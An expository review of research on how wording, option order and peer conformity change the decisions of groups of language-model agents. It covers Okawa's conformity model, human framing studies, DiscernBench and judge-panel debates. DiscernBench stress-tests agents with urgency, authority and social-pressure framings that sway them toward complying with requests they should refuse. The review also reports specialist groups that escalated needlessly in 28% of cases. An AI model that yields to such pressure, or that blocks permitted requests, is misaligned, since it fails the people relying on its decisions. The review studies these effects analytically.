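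- β is the inverse of the noise in the agents' choices. Okawa identifies the noise with the sampling temperature T, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words, so β = 1/T.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

The term J · m(t) + h adds the pull of the group to the agent's own lean. Okawa assumes that an agent under a total push F chooses the sure program with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2βF)). Subtracting the probability that it chooses the gamble from this gives the average answer, tanh(βF). Replacing F with J · m(t) + h gives the equation.

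Okawa's equation can represent a frame as a small push h, positive for lives saved and negative for lives lost. Okawa did not test this application. The leans in her experiments came from the models' training or from an artificial adjustment to the probability of a word.

Let βh be 0.1 under the lives-saved wording and −0.1 under the lives-lost wording. Agents answer alone in the first round, so their average under the lives-saved wording is tanh(0.1), or about 0.1, which is a 55/45 split in favour of the sure program. Later rounds also depend on βJ, the strength of conformity relative to noise.

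| Round | Share choosing the sure program, βJ = 0.5 | Share choosing the sure program, βJ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 57% | 62% |
| 3 | 59% | 72% |
| 5 | 59% | 89% |
| 7 | 60% | 94% |
| Long run | 60% | 95% |

The same percentages apply to the gamble under the lives-lost wording, so a framing gap of 0.10 among agents answering alone grows to about 0.20 with weak conformity and 0.89 with strong conformity.

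For small pushes and βJ below 1, tanh(x) is close to x, and the long-run average is approximately

m ≈ βh / (1 − βJ)

At βJ = 0.5, this doubles the push. As βJ approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit, and beyond 1 the approximation no longer holds. Okawa identifies βJ = 1 as the critical threshold, below which a group with no lean drifts back to an even split after a chance majority. Above it, the majority reinforces itself, and even a tiny push is enough to determine which option it favors.

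Conformity can also shrink the gap. Suppose the agents strongly prefer the sure program for reasons unrelated to the wording, so that βh is 1.1 under one frame and 0.9 under the other. Alone, they choose the sure program about 90% and 86% of the time. With βJ = 1.5, those shares rise to 99.4% and 99.1%, and the gap falls from about 4 percentage points to 0.3. As with voting, both shares are so close to 100% that they can't differ by much. The gap also shrinks if J is negative, meaning that agents move away from their peers' answers. At βJ = −0.5, a small push has only two thirds of the effect it would have on agents deciding alone.

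The equation describes a group so large that chance averages out. Okawa notes that debates usually have between three and ten agents, so she changes the equation in two ways. She replaces J with the pull of a single peer multiplied by the number of peers each agent reads, which means that adding agents can be enough to push a debate across the threshold. She also adds a random term to each round, roughly equal to one over the square root of the number of peers. For ten agents who all read one another, this term is about a third, three times the first-round average of 0.1 in the example above. In small groups, the sharp threshold becomes a gradual change.

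Chance can even send a group in the direction opposite to its frame. With βJ = 1.5 and βh = 0.1, the tipping point is about 40% support for the sure program. If ten agents each choose it with probability 0.55, three or fewer do so about one time in ten, and under the equation support then falls to roughly 10%. Such reversals alone would reduce the average framing gap from 0.89 to about 0.72. A single strong consensus is therefore weak evidence of the wording's effect, since a rerun with the same wording could end in an equally strong consensus for the other option.

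### Okawa's experiments

Okawa first looked for this behaviour in two realistic tasks, both with seven rounds of debate and sampling temperatures up to 1.5. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, acted as financial advisers. Each proposed how to invest $10,000, then read the other proposals and revised its own. Okawa measured how much of the money went to American assets, averaged over 50 runs. In the other task, six copies of GPT-3.5 or six of GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to 148 questions, with one answer from each model. The bias in this task was a preference for answers from the judges' own model.

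At low temperatures, the groups' first-round leans turned into a biased consensus within one or two more rounds, while groups at higher temperatures resisted their initial leans better. The biased judges also agreed less with human ratings, and the biased portfolios earned less relative to a global stock fund. However, Okawa measured returns over only about five weeks and warns that they are unreliable over such a short period.

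Okawa then turned to tasks with no right answer, where any strong consensus must reflect a bias. Agents chose between the symbols O and I, or assigned sets of duties to Jane or John. Each agent saw only the others' choices, not their reasoning. Okawa could also control the bias directly by making one option more likely by a set amount. Across eleven models from five families, low temperatures turned weak biases into near-unanimity, and high temperatures prevented this. Showing each agent fewer of its peers' choices also weakened the consensus, as the equation implies.

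Temperature is an awkward way to test for conformity, however, because it also affects agents that have no peers. In the equation, a solitary agent with h = 0.1 chooses its preferred option 55% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.1. Ten copies at the lower temperature would mostly agree even if they never saw each other's answers. A lean that grows between rounds is better evidence that the agents influence each other. Okawa did find such growth, although answering repeatedly might also strengthen a lean.

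Okawa's estimates of conformity give another reason for caution. She fitted the equation to round-to-round changes in the Jane and John task. DeepSeek V3 showed the strongest pull towards peers, and the Llama models and the base version of Qwen showed a weaker one. The GPT models had negative values, which in the equation would make discussion shrink a framing effect. Yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano were among those that went from weak leans to near-unanimity at low temperatures. Perhaps the low temperature contributed more to that change than conformity did.

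Mixing different models in a group reduced the bias. Okawa ran three-agent debates at a temperature of 1.2 with GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, and varied the artificial lean. When all three agents were the same model, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 (15% to 75% of answers for one of the options). In mixed groups, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2 (25% to 60%). This is the closest of her experiments to a framing test, because the lean comes from outside and varies while the agents stay the same. But the wider range covers three kinds of group, so neither range is the framing gap of any particular group.

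The equation offers an explanation. In a mixed group, the next round's average is the average of several S-shaped curves, one for each type of agent, and this averaged curve is less steep than that of the most conformist type. For example, suppose half the agents have βJ = 1.5, the other half ignore their peers (βJ = 0), and all have βh = 0.1. The group then settles at about 65% for the sure program, whereas a group of only conformists would reach 95%.

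Okawa also tried adding variety by running copies of one model at different temperatures. She used groups of six, with two agents each at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and groups of ten, with two agents each at five temperatures from 1.3 to 1.7. In both the investing and the judging task, these groups were less biased and performed better than groups with a single temperature.

### Groups whose members see different frames

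Kerr and colleagues analyzed only groups whose members all had the same information. If the wording pushes members in opposite directions, a designer can instead give some members one wording and the rest the other. The group then has no single frame, but the designer can still define a gap by comparing the group's decisions before and after the members swap wordings.

Each of the nine independent voters in the earlier example chooses the sure program with probability 0.60 under one wording and 0.40 under the other. If five of them read the first wording and four read the second, the majority chooses the sure program with probability 0.53. Reversing the split lowers the probability to 0.47. That is a gap of about 0.06, compared with a gap of 0.47 when everyone reads the same wording. If the group could be split equally between the wordings, the gap would be zero.

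Strong conformity can produce a lopsided decision even when the framing pushes cancel. Let half of a large group have βh = 0.1 and the other half −0.1. The pushes cancel at an even split, and with βJ = 0.5 the group stays there. With βJ = 1.5, the even split is unstable, and any chance majority grows until about 93% of the agents agree. Chance then decides which side wins, rather than the frame or anything of substance. A designer who checked only the framing gap would find none, and might mistake this random outcome for a considered judgment.

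A mixed group could also lose its framing gap for a better reason, if its members recognize that the two wordings are equivalent. The group decision would be the same as if their opposing pushes had cancelled. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by then giving each member a new problem of the same kind to answer alone. Members should follow the wording less if they had understood the equivalence, but would still follow it if their pushes had only cancelled.

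### Framing experiments with human groups

Human groups have given mixed results when all the members see the same frame. *From individual preference construction to group decisions* (Milch, Weber and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment with 34 groups of three, recruited from clubs and workplaces, mostly around Columbia University, so the members already knew one another. The groups discussed a version of the disease problem in which West Nile virus threatened 600 students. In 18 groups, each member had already made the decision alone under the same wording. The other 16 groups first saw the problem together.

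| | Sure program chosen, described as gains | Sure program chosen, described as losses | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals (54) | 50% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Groups whose members had already decided (18) | 50% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Groups new to the problem (16) | 40% | 17% | 0.23 |

Milch and colleagues had expected groups to be less sensitive to the frame, especially groups new to the problem. The data don't establish either claim. Among the groups alone, the effect of the frame was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between groups and individuals. The 17% in the last row is one group out of six. Kerr and colleagues had warned that a study with many individuals and few groups can easily detect a bias in the individuals and miss an equally large one in the groups.

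A majority of three independent voters with the individuals' probabilities would choose the sure program 50% of the time under gains and 10% under losses, a gap of 40 percentage points. The groups whose members had already decided chose it 50% and 20% of the time. Only ten such groups were in the loss condition, so the difference between 10% and 20% is a single group, and the results can't distinguish simple voting from a discussion that changed nothing.

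Individuals gave reasons about helping or saving people about twice as often under the gain wording as under the loss wording. After the same people discussed the problem in groups, that difference disappeared from the groups' reasons, but the frame influenced their choices as much as before. Discussion can evidently remove some of a frame's vocabulary without changing the decision. Certainty seemed to matter more. Nine of the 12 groups whose written reasons mentioned it chose the sure program, while 20 of the 22 that didn't mention it chose the gamble. However, the groups wrote their reasons after deciding, so some may have been justifications rather than causes.

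In a second task, groups chose between a smaller cash prize now and a larger one in three months. One version described the choice as delaying the prize and the other as speeding it up, so the two were nearly but not strictly equivalent. Milch and colleagues used the choices to calculate what a dollar in a year's time was worth to each group today. For groups new to the problem, it was worth 94 cents under the delay version and 57 cents under the speed-up version. Individuals leaned slightly the other way, with 54 and 64 cents, although that difference was not significant. A majority vote can widen or narrow a gap between independent voters but cannot reverse it, so voting alone could not have produced the groups' result. The groups that were new to the delay version also talked for about seven minutes on average, at least twice as long as the others, and often mentioned the needs of their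 group. Considering the question together from the start seems to have changed what the members were deciding about.

Milch and colleagues describe two older experiments that had appeared to conflict. In 1986, Neale and colleagues found a smaller framing effect when people reconsidered problems in groups under the same wording. In 1993, Paese and colleagues found a larger effect on their version of the disease problem, at least under the gain wording. Paese and colleagues also gave some groups the opposite wording from the one their members had read alone, and the framing effect shrank in those groups.

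Yaniv's *Group diversity and decision quality* (2011) compared groups whose members had all seen the same wording with groups whose members had seen different wordings. In the same-frame groups, preferences became more extreme than those of individuals, and the framing effect grew. In the mixed-frame groups, preferences converged and the framing effect fell to zero. Both the voting calculation and Okawa's equation predict this pattern, but the result doesn't show whether the members' pushes cancelled or the members understood that the wordings were equivalent.

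Groups of language models might behave differently from human groups for several reasons. Agents in a standard debate first answer alone, so the closest human comparison is groups whose members had already decided individually. The unusual results from groups that first saw the prize question together may not occur in such debates, particularly as the agents have no shared winnings to spend. Copies of one model also differ from each other far less than three colleagues do, so their differences do less to weaken a shared bias.

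The wording may also influence a debate among models for longer than a debate among people. People usually read a problem once and then discuss it in their own words, so the effect of the original wording can fade. If a debate program repeats the question in every round, the push h persists, and in a mixed-frame debate half the agents would keep seeing each wording until the end.

On the other hand, the peers' answers could expose every agent to both descriptions by the second round. A capable model could easily work out that the descriptions match, but it might instead mistake them for a disagreement about the facts, since one peer writes about 200 survivors and another about 400 deaths, and neither mentions the total of 600 people. Mixed frames would be an easy remedy to try, because a designer only has to change a line in some of the prompts, but Yaniv's result with people doesn't guarantee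 that it would work.

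## Experiments that reword the question put to a group

Researchers have often reworded questions for single language models, but rarely for groups. The single-model experiments are still relevant to groups because a vote or discussion starts from answers that members give on their own.

### How far wording sways a single model

In the test with the most models, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to choose A or B as if they were human voters. Anyone who chooses A survives, but anyone who chooses B survives only if at least half of all voters choose B. One version of the question describes the risk to the individual, who will survive with A and may die with B. The other describes the result for everyone: if most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, nobody dies.

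Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the individual version and 68.8% of answers to the collective version, a framing gap of 64.5 percentage points. The rate rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral models, from 0% to 71% for Claude models, from 9% to 71% for GPT models, and only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek models.

These two versions are less clearly equivalent than the two versions of the disease problem. The fact that A is safe is explicit only in the individual version, and the fact that everyone can survive only in the collective one. A reader can infer the missing fact only by assuming that the text mentions every way to die. The wording may also change how a voter expects others to vote. Since B is safe only if many people choose it, a voter who thinks the collective wording will attract others to B has more reason to choose it too.

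Although Wang and Zhang call the models agents, no model saw another's answer. They predicted that this isolation would make the framing effect larger than it is in groups that communicate, but they did not test such groups. In an independent vote of nine answers drawn at random from their pool, B would almost never win a majority under the individual wording but would win one about 89% of the time under the collective wording.

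Gain and loss wording also has large effects on models that answer directly. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote four scenarios about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, a safe option keeps one third of what is at risk, and a gamble keeps everything or nothing. Six models saw every scenario in both wordings. Before choosing, they could read either no information cards or up to two, three or four of seven, on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table gives the framing gap in percentage points. Almost every figure is based on 120 runs per wording.

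| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Reading cards resembles a discussion in that the model sees more about the options, often in both wordings, before it decides. The gap shrank a lot for most models. However, most of the added details counted against the gamble, so the cards may have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording. The prompt format also changed between no cards and two. GPT-4o-mini ended with a larger gap than it started with, so seeing both descriptions evidently does not always shrink the gap.

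Rewording a question can change a model's advice without reversing it. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and asked seven models whether the person should go ahead. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. Typically, the gain wording gave a 60% chance of success and the loss wording a 40% chance of not succeeding. The answer differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.63% were direct reversals between yes and no. The most common change was from uncertain under the gain wording to no under the loss wording. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed in 34.3% of comparisons across wordings and in 7.1% of comparisons between repeated runs of one wording, so random variation between runs explains only a small part of the effect.

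*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles. It found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were largely insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models were more sensitive than 360 human participants. But it scored a model as consistent if its choice reversed between the gain and loss versions. That makes sense if the loss version turns a chance of winning $100 into a chance of losing $100, which is a different outcome, so the result may not carry over to framings that describe the same outcome in different words. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the insensitive models, yet Zhang and colleagues found that its advice changed in 32.6% of cases, and GPT-5's in 33.4%.

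Moral and legal questions show similar effects, at least in small models. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite dilemmas, Supreme Court cases, medical triage problems and conflicts between personal obligations so that they favoured whichever option the tested model had not chosen. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters changed their decisions in 28.6% of cases on average. Rewriting a scenario to bring out different values had the strongest effect, changing 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for an ordinary paraphrase. More vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase. Some of the value-laden rewrites are only loosely equivalent to the originals. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably judge the two differently.

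### DiscernBench

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a group with a single model under reworded questions. It contains 600 scenarios built from public records such as aviation accident reports and emergency management files. In each scenario, the model receives a request and must cooperate, refuse, or escalate the decision to a higher authority. Each of the three answers is correct in a third of the scenarios. The majority answer of three human annotators matched the official answer 96% of the time.

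Every request comes in four framings. In one scenario, a pilot has not completed the night training the company normally requires for an aircraft. The neutral request is "Take the scheduled BN2A passenger flight tonight." The urgent version adds "We need to finalize tonight's schedule now", the authority version begins "As chief pilot, I'm assigning you", and the social-conformity version includes a request to "help the team". The pilot should refuse in all four cases.

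Sheshanarayana and Magar tested eight models in three arrangements:

- A single agent reads the scenario and the request and decides.
- One specialist checks the request for policy violations, hidden harm and the need for oversight, and recommends an answer. A final decider, running on the same model, reads the recommendation and decides.
- Three specialists divide those checks between them. If their recommendations differ, each reads the others' and may revise its own. A final decider then reads the request and the specialists' latest recommendations and decides.

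The measure of consistency is the share of scenarios in which the decision was the same under all four framings.

| Model | Single agent | One specialist and a decider | Three specialists and a decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 82.2% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.8% | 85.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.8% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 83.5% | 80.7% | 76.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.8% | 81.2% | 71.8% |
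| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 75.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.0% | 81.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.3% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| Average | 83.9% | 82.0% | 72.6% |

With three specialists, every model was 7 to 17 percentage points less consistent than it was alone. Adding one specialist had mixed effects. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-2.5-32B more consistent, so a second look at the question can also reduce the effect of wording.

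Sheshanarayana and Magar also counted how often each kind of pressure changed the decision the same arrangement had made under neutral wording. The rates below are averages over the eight models.

| Arrangement | Urgency | Authority | Social conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8.1% | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| One specialist and a decider | 9.3% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| Three specialists and a decider | 15.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |

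The rate was higher for the group of specialists than for the single agent, for every model and every kind of pressure. Sheshanarayana and Magar describe authority and social conformity as especially disruptive to the group. But on these averages, authority changed the fewest decisions, and the rate varied much less between the three kinds of pressure than between the arrangements.

Sheshanarayana and Magar told the three specialists not to let urgency, authority or teamwork language change their judgment unless the facts changed. The single agent's greater consistency is more surprising because it got no such warning. The final decider's printed prompt doesn't include the warning either, so this language could still have affected the decision at the last step.

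### Was it the discussion or the final decider?

Sheshanarayana and Magar attribute much of the group's behaviour to the final decider, which often sided with a lone specialist against the other two. With Mistral Small, the decider followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time and a lone recommendation to cooperate 0.2% of the time. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it followed lone refusals 89.6% of the time, and with Llama-3.2-3B, it followed lone recommendations to cooperate 80.5% of the time.

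A decider with this habit can enlarge a small framing effect, as can any group in which one advocate is enough. In an invented example, urgent wording raises each of three independent specialists' chances of recommending escalation from 5% to 10%. If one recommendation is enough to escalate, the group's chance of escalating rises from 14% to 27%. Under majority voting, it rises from 0.7% to 2.8%. The specialists in the experiment recommended different answers in 55% of cases on average, so a decider could often side with one of them.

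When Sheshanarayana and Magar replaced the decider with a majority vote over the specialists' first recommendations, consistency averaged 84.0%, almost exactly the single agent's level. But this vote leaves out the discussion as well as the decider. For three models, they also ran a version that separates the two, in which a decider reads the specialists' first recommendations without any discussion.

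| Arrangement | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 84.8% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Three specialists, majority vote | 79.8% | 80.7% | 88.0% |
| Three specialists, decider | 76.5% | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| Three specialists, discussion, decider | 74.9% | 71.8% | 69.2% |

Averaged over these three models, consistency is about 2 points lower with the vote than with the single agent. It drops by another 4 points when a decider replaces the vote, and by another 7 when the specialists discuss their recommendations first. On average, then, the discussion lowered consistency more than the decider did, although it made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

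Several details make this division uncertain. The vote excludes cases in which the specialists gave three different answers, and wording probably changes the decision most easily in those cases. The printed prompts for the version without discussion differ from the others and omit the warning to ignore pressure. For Phi-4, removing any one of the three specialists also raised consistency to between 80% and 83%, although those versions apparently kept the discussion. For Llama-3.1-8B, removing the specialist on oversight raised it to 85.3%, nearly the single agent's level. The effect of discussion therefore seems to depend on who takes part. A cleaner experiment would add a majority vote after the discussion and use the same prompts throughout.

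### Other explanations for the drop

The pressure framing may carry information. "We need to finalize tonight's schedule now" suggests there is little time to consult a supervisor, which bears on whether to escalate. The authority framing adds less, because the scenario already gives the role of the person asking. Such information could justify some changes of decision, but the single agent read the same words and changed its mind less often. If the group was making better use of the information, it should have been right more often than the single agent, but by the official answers it was right 55.5% of the time and the single agent 59.1%.

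Chance could also explain part of the difference. Sheshanarayana and Magar ran each model once in each arrangement, and their confidence intervals cover the choice of scenarios but not the variation between runs. A single agent writes one answer, while the group writes four, or seven if the specialists disagree, and each additional answer is another opportunity for random change. Running the neutral wording twice would have shown how often the group changes its decision without any pressure.

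Pressure did not consistently lower the group's accuracy, which averaged 55.9% under neutral wording, 54.5% under urgency, 56.0% under authority and 55.4% under social conformity, even though each kind of pressure changed about 15% of decisions. These changes could be random, or they could reflect a steady shift towards cooperation that corrected some decisions and made others wrong. Comparing the shares of cooperate, refuse and escalate decisions under each framing would distinguish the two explanations, and would also give a framing gap in the usual sense.

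Some of the single agents were consistent because they gave most requests the same answer, whatever their merits. Qwen-2.5-7B's scores imply that, working alone, it cooperated with about four in five requests, although only a third deserved it. With three specialists, its consistency fell from 87.0% to 71.0%, but its accuracy rose from 40.8% to 53.2%. Llama-3.2-3B also became less consistent and more accurate. For these two models, consistency may have fallen partly because the group's answers had started to depend on the merits of the request. This doesn't explain the results for the two Gemini models, Qwen-2.5-32B, Mistral Small and Phi-4, which became both less consistent and less accurate.

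The group's design was also unusual, because all three specialists looked for reasons not to comply and none was assigned to argue for cooperation. In 28.3% of cases across the eight models, the group escalated when it should have cooperated or refused, compared with 3.8% for the single agent. Sheshanarayana and Magar attribute the pattern to this design and don't extend it to group deliberation in general. A debate among agents with identical instructions, like the one Du and colleagues introduced, might produce different results.

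The models date from 2024 and 2025, and five of the eight have 14 billion parameters or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably the strongest, still lost 10 points of consistency, so the effect is not confined to weak models. It is not known whether the effect persists in the models of late 2026.

### Other experiments with groups

No published study appears to have tested the same group of language models under equivalent gain and loss wordings and compared its framing gap with a single model's. The same seems to be true for equivalent versions of a moral or legal question. Yaniv found that the framing effect disappeared in mixed-frame groups, but those groups consisted of people.

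*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) comes closest to a framing test on moral questions. It compares models judging dilemmas alone with the same models judging in groups. In dilemmas involving direct personal harm, groups of three rated harming someone for the greater good as more acceptable than single models did. A further test separated harmful acts, such as flipping a switch, from harmful omissions, such as failing to divert a train. For harmful acts, groups of Qwen3 and QwQ moved strongly towards the utilitarian answer, while groups of Qwen2.5 moved away from it. This shows that discussion can shift answers in opposite directions depending on the model, but it doesn't test framing, because acting and failing to act are different events rather than two descriptions of the same event.

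In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), groups of agents became more biased over more iterations, and the increase was often largest when every agent could read every other agent's messages. Adding a neutral text was sometimes enough to start the increase, and later agents then treated the first agent's reasoning as confirmation. The experiment changes the content of the prompt, so it doesn't test how the group would respond to two equivalent prompts. The result is consistent with Okawa's finding that a small initial lean can grow between rounds.

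By contrast, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that about 70% to 80% of simulated jurors' decisions did not change when the jurors also read a statement from the defendant. Because the statement adds evidence about remorse or motive, the unchanged decisions may reflect a failure to weigh new evidence rather than consistency. The same jurors might still change their verdicts if an experimenter reworded the facts of the case.

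The evidence for damping is therefore indirect. In DiscernBench, a majority vote of three specialists was more consistent than the single agent for four of the eight models, including Qwen-2.5-32B, whose consistency rose from 79.8% to 89.1%. The specialists had separate tasks and a warning about pressure, so they weren't identical copies of the single agent, and for three of the four models the vote excluded at least 200 of the 2,400 cases as ties. Still, several opinions can evidently produce a steadier decision than one if the models don't discuss them and no single model makes the final decision.

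### Prompting and training models to resist frames

A designer who can't rely on discussion to remove a framing effect could remove it beforehand by rewording the question. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three single models by stating both probabilities in every question. If a person mentioned only a 40% chance of failure, the prompt also gave the 60% chance of success. The share of cases in which advice differed between the two wordings fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the difference between repeated runs of one wording. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities themselves and ignore the framing reduced the share only to 22.8%. It is apparently easier for these models to use a balanced description than to produce one when told to.

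Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DEFRAME*, tested a method that rewrites a question in the opposite framing, derives guidelines for a fair answer, and asks the model to revise its first response. This resembles what might happen in a good discussion, when one member restates the problem and the others think again. On questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, where the correct answer was that the text did not give enough information, the method reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative framings by an average of 92% across eight models. Other debiasing prompts reduced the average bias but often left the difference between framings, and sometimes increased it. The paired questions are not always strictly equivalent, since "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" are different claims.

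Hwang and colleagues got worse results from simple fixes. In their moral, medical and legal cases, existing prompts meant to counter framing made decisions less stable, as did an existing method that adjusts a model's internal activity. This may be because a scenario that emphasizes safety has no single opposite to put beside it, as a probability does. Their own method, VALIGN, gives the model a stable statement of values, steers its internal activity towards the option those values favour, and removes the directions in that activity that respond to time pressure and vivid description. It reduced changes of decision for every type of framing and every model they tested. VALIGN needs access to the model's internals, so designers can use it with open models but usually not with commercial models available only through a provider's interface.

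Training may also help. Ge and colleagues compared open models that shared a base but differed in later training. The versions trained for mathematical reasoning behaved more like ideal maximizers of expected payoff, while other parts of the training had little effect. A group of such models would start with smaller differences between framings, assuming that Ge and colleagues tested equivalent descriptions, which is in doubt.

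None of these researchers tested their methods on a group of agents. Stating both probabilities looks easiest to adapt, as a way to put the question into a standard form before the debate. For requests like those in DiscernBench, the standard form could be a neutral request. Standardizing the question would be more reliable than warning each agent, because the warning didn't make the specialists' final decisions steadier than the single agent's. But if the model that rewrites the question keeps the original emphasis, every agent will read that version and none will have the original to compare it with.

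## Experiments that change the order of options and speakers

Two wordings may differ slightly in meaning, but a reordered question can keep every sentence intact. Experimenters have reordered groups' discussions in three ways:

- They swap the options. The group compares answer A with answer B, and then compares B with A.
- They rearrange finished messages. Several agents have already written their answers, and the experimenter changes the order in which those answers appear in the next prompt.
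- They rearrange the speakers. The agents take turns, and the experimenter changes who goes first.

Rearranging the speakers also changes what they write. An agent that used to answer alone now reads other answers first and may respond differently. Its new message influences everyone who speaks after it. The experimenter measures these effects together.

The order of options can affect a single model's answer, and a group can amplify or dampen that effect. Speaking order exists only in a group, so any effect of speaking order comes from the group. This effect also differs from the agenda example, in which the order of votes changed the decision without changing any member's preferences.

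### Swapping the answers that a panel judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and such judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether groups of judges do this more or less than single judges. They used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and 439 pairs from CALM-Alignment, a set with human preferences. A judge scored both answers in a pair, and the answer with the higher score won. Ma and colleagues then swapped the two answers in every agent's prompt and measured consistency as the share of pairs that received the same verdict in both orders.

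In the debates, a judge gives scores and reasons. A critic then criticizes them and gives its own scores, and the judge keeps or revises its verdict. The exchange runs for three rounds, and the judge's last verdict is the group's decision. The table shows the consistency for MT-Bench.

| Judge | Critic | Judge alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Copy of itself | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
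| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.642 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Copy of itself | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.744 | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Copy of itself | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.814 | 0.765 | 0.775 |
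| DeepSeek-V3 | Copy of itself | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 |

The first round lowered consistency for every pairing on both sets of answers, by an average of about 9 percentage points. Later rounds made no significant difference on average.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies position bias. However, they encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, and a critic that always argues for the other side can lower consistency without any position bias. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reverse its verdict in a random 8% of debates, whatever the order of the answers. Ignoring ties, this alone would lower consistency from 0.772 to about 0.69, which is roughly how far it fell for R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B with a copy of itself as critic. A rate of 21% would explain the drop to 0.594 with DeepSeek-V3 as critic.

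The paper's other tests also suggest a general loss of stability. Ma and colleagues padded one of the answers or told the agents that most people favoured one of them. In the first round of debate, consistency fell by about 8 percentage points in the padding test (verbosity bias) and 4 points in the majority test (bandwagon bias). It fell most, by 11 points, when judges had to reason through the task before assessing the answers, a change unrelated to position or popularity.

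An experimenter could distinguish position bias from random persuasion by running each debate twice in the same order and counting how often the first-listed answer wins. Position bias would push verdicts towards the same slot in both orders, while random persuasion would change them in both directions.

### Panels with a meta-judge

In Ma and colleagues' other kind of group, the models don't debate. Two to four different models judge the pair separately, and a meta-judge reads their judgments in shuffled order. The meta-judge picks one of the judgments as the verdict in "select" mode and writes its own verdict in "conclude" mode.

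When Ma and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, these groups were about as consistent as single judges, and larger panels were sometimes more consistent. With all four models on the panel and GPT-4o-mini concluding, consistency on CALM-Alignment was 0.854, compared with 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini alone and 0.823 for the best single judge. Across meta-judges and both sets of answers, panels of four in conclude mode gained about 3 percentage points. Panels of two in select mode did slightly worse than single judges.

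This is probably because different models make different mistakes, which partly cancel when the models judge separately. These judges also had no instructions to disagree. But having a single model make the final decision does not always keep decisions steady, as DiscernBench showed.

### A critic without position bias

Ma and colleagues also tried adding an agent whose judgment did not depend on the order of the answers. In a language model, each word normally draws only on earlier words and carries information about its position. A method called PINE changes both mechanisms so that the model treats the two answers symmetrically. Ma and colleagues applied PINE to an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, and used the modified model as the critic.

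| Judge and set of answers | Judge alone | PINE critic, round 1 | PINE critic, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MT-Bench | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CALM-Alignment | 0.793 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MT-Bench | 0.814 | 0.802 | 0.821 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, CALM-Alignment | 0.823 | 0.781 | 0.788 |

Consistency rose with each round and was higher than with any ordinary critic of the same judge. The results are less impressive compared with the judge alone, since Llama-3.3-70B gained almost nothing on MT-Bench and lost 3.5 points on CALM-Alignment. The critic with PINE was also an older model and may have been less persuasive, which would keep verdicts stable regardless of PINE. Using the same model without PINE as the critic would test this.

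The PINE model made little difference on the panels. In select mode, meta-judges chose its judgments less often than chance, so they evidently did not detect that its judgments were less biased.

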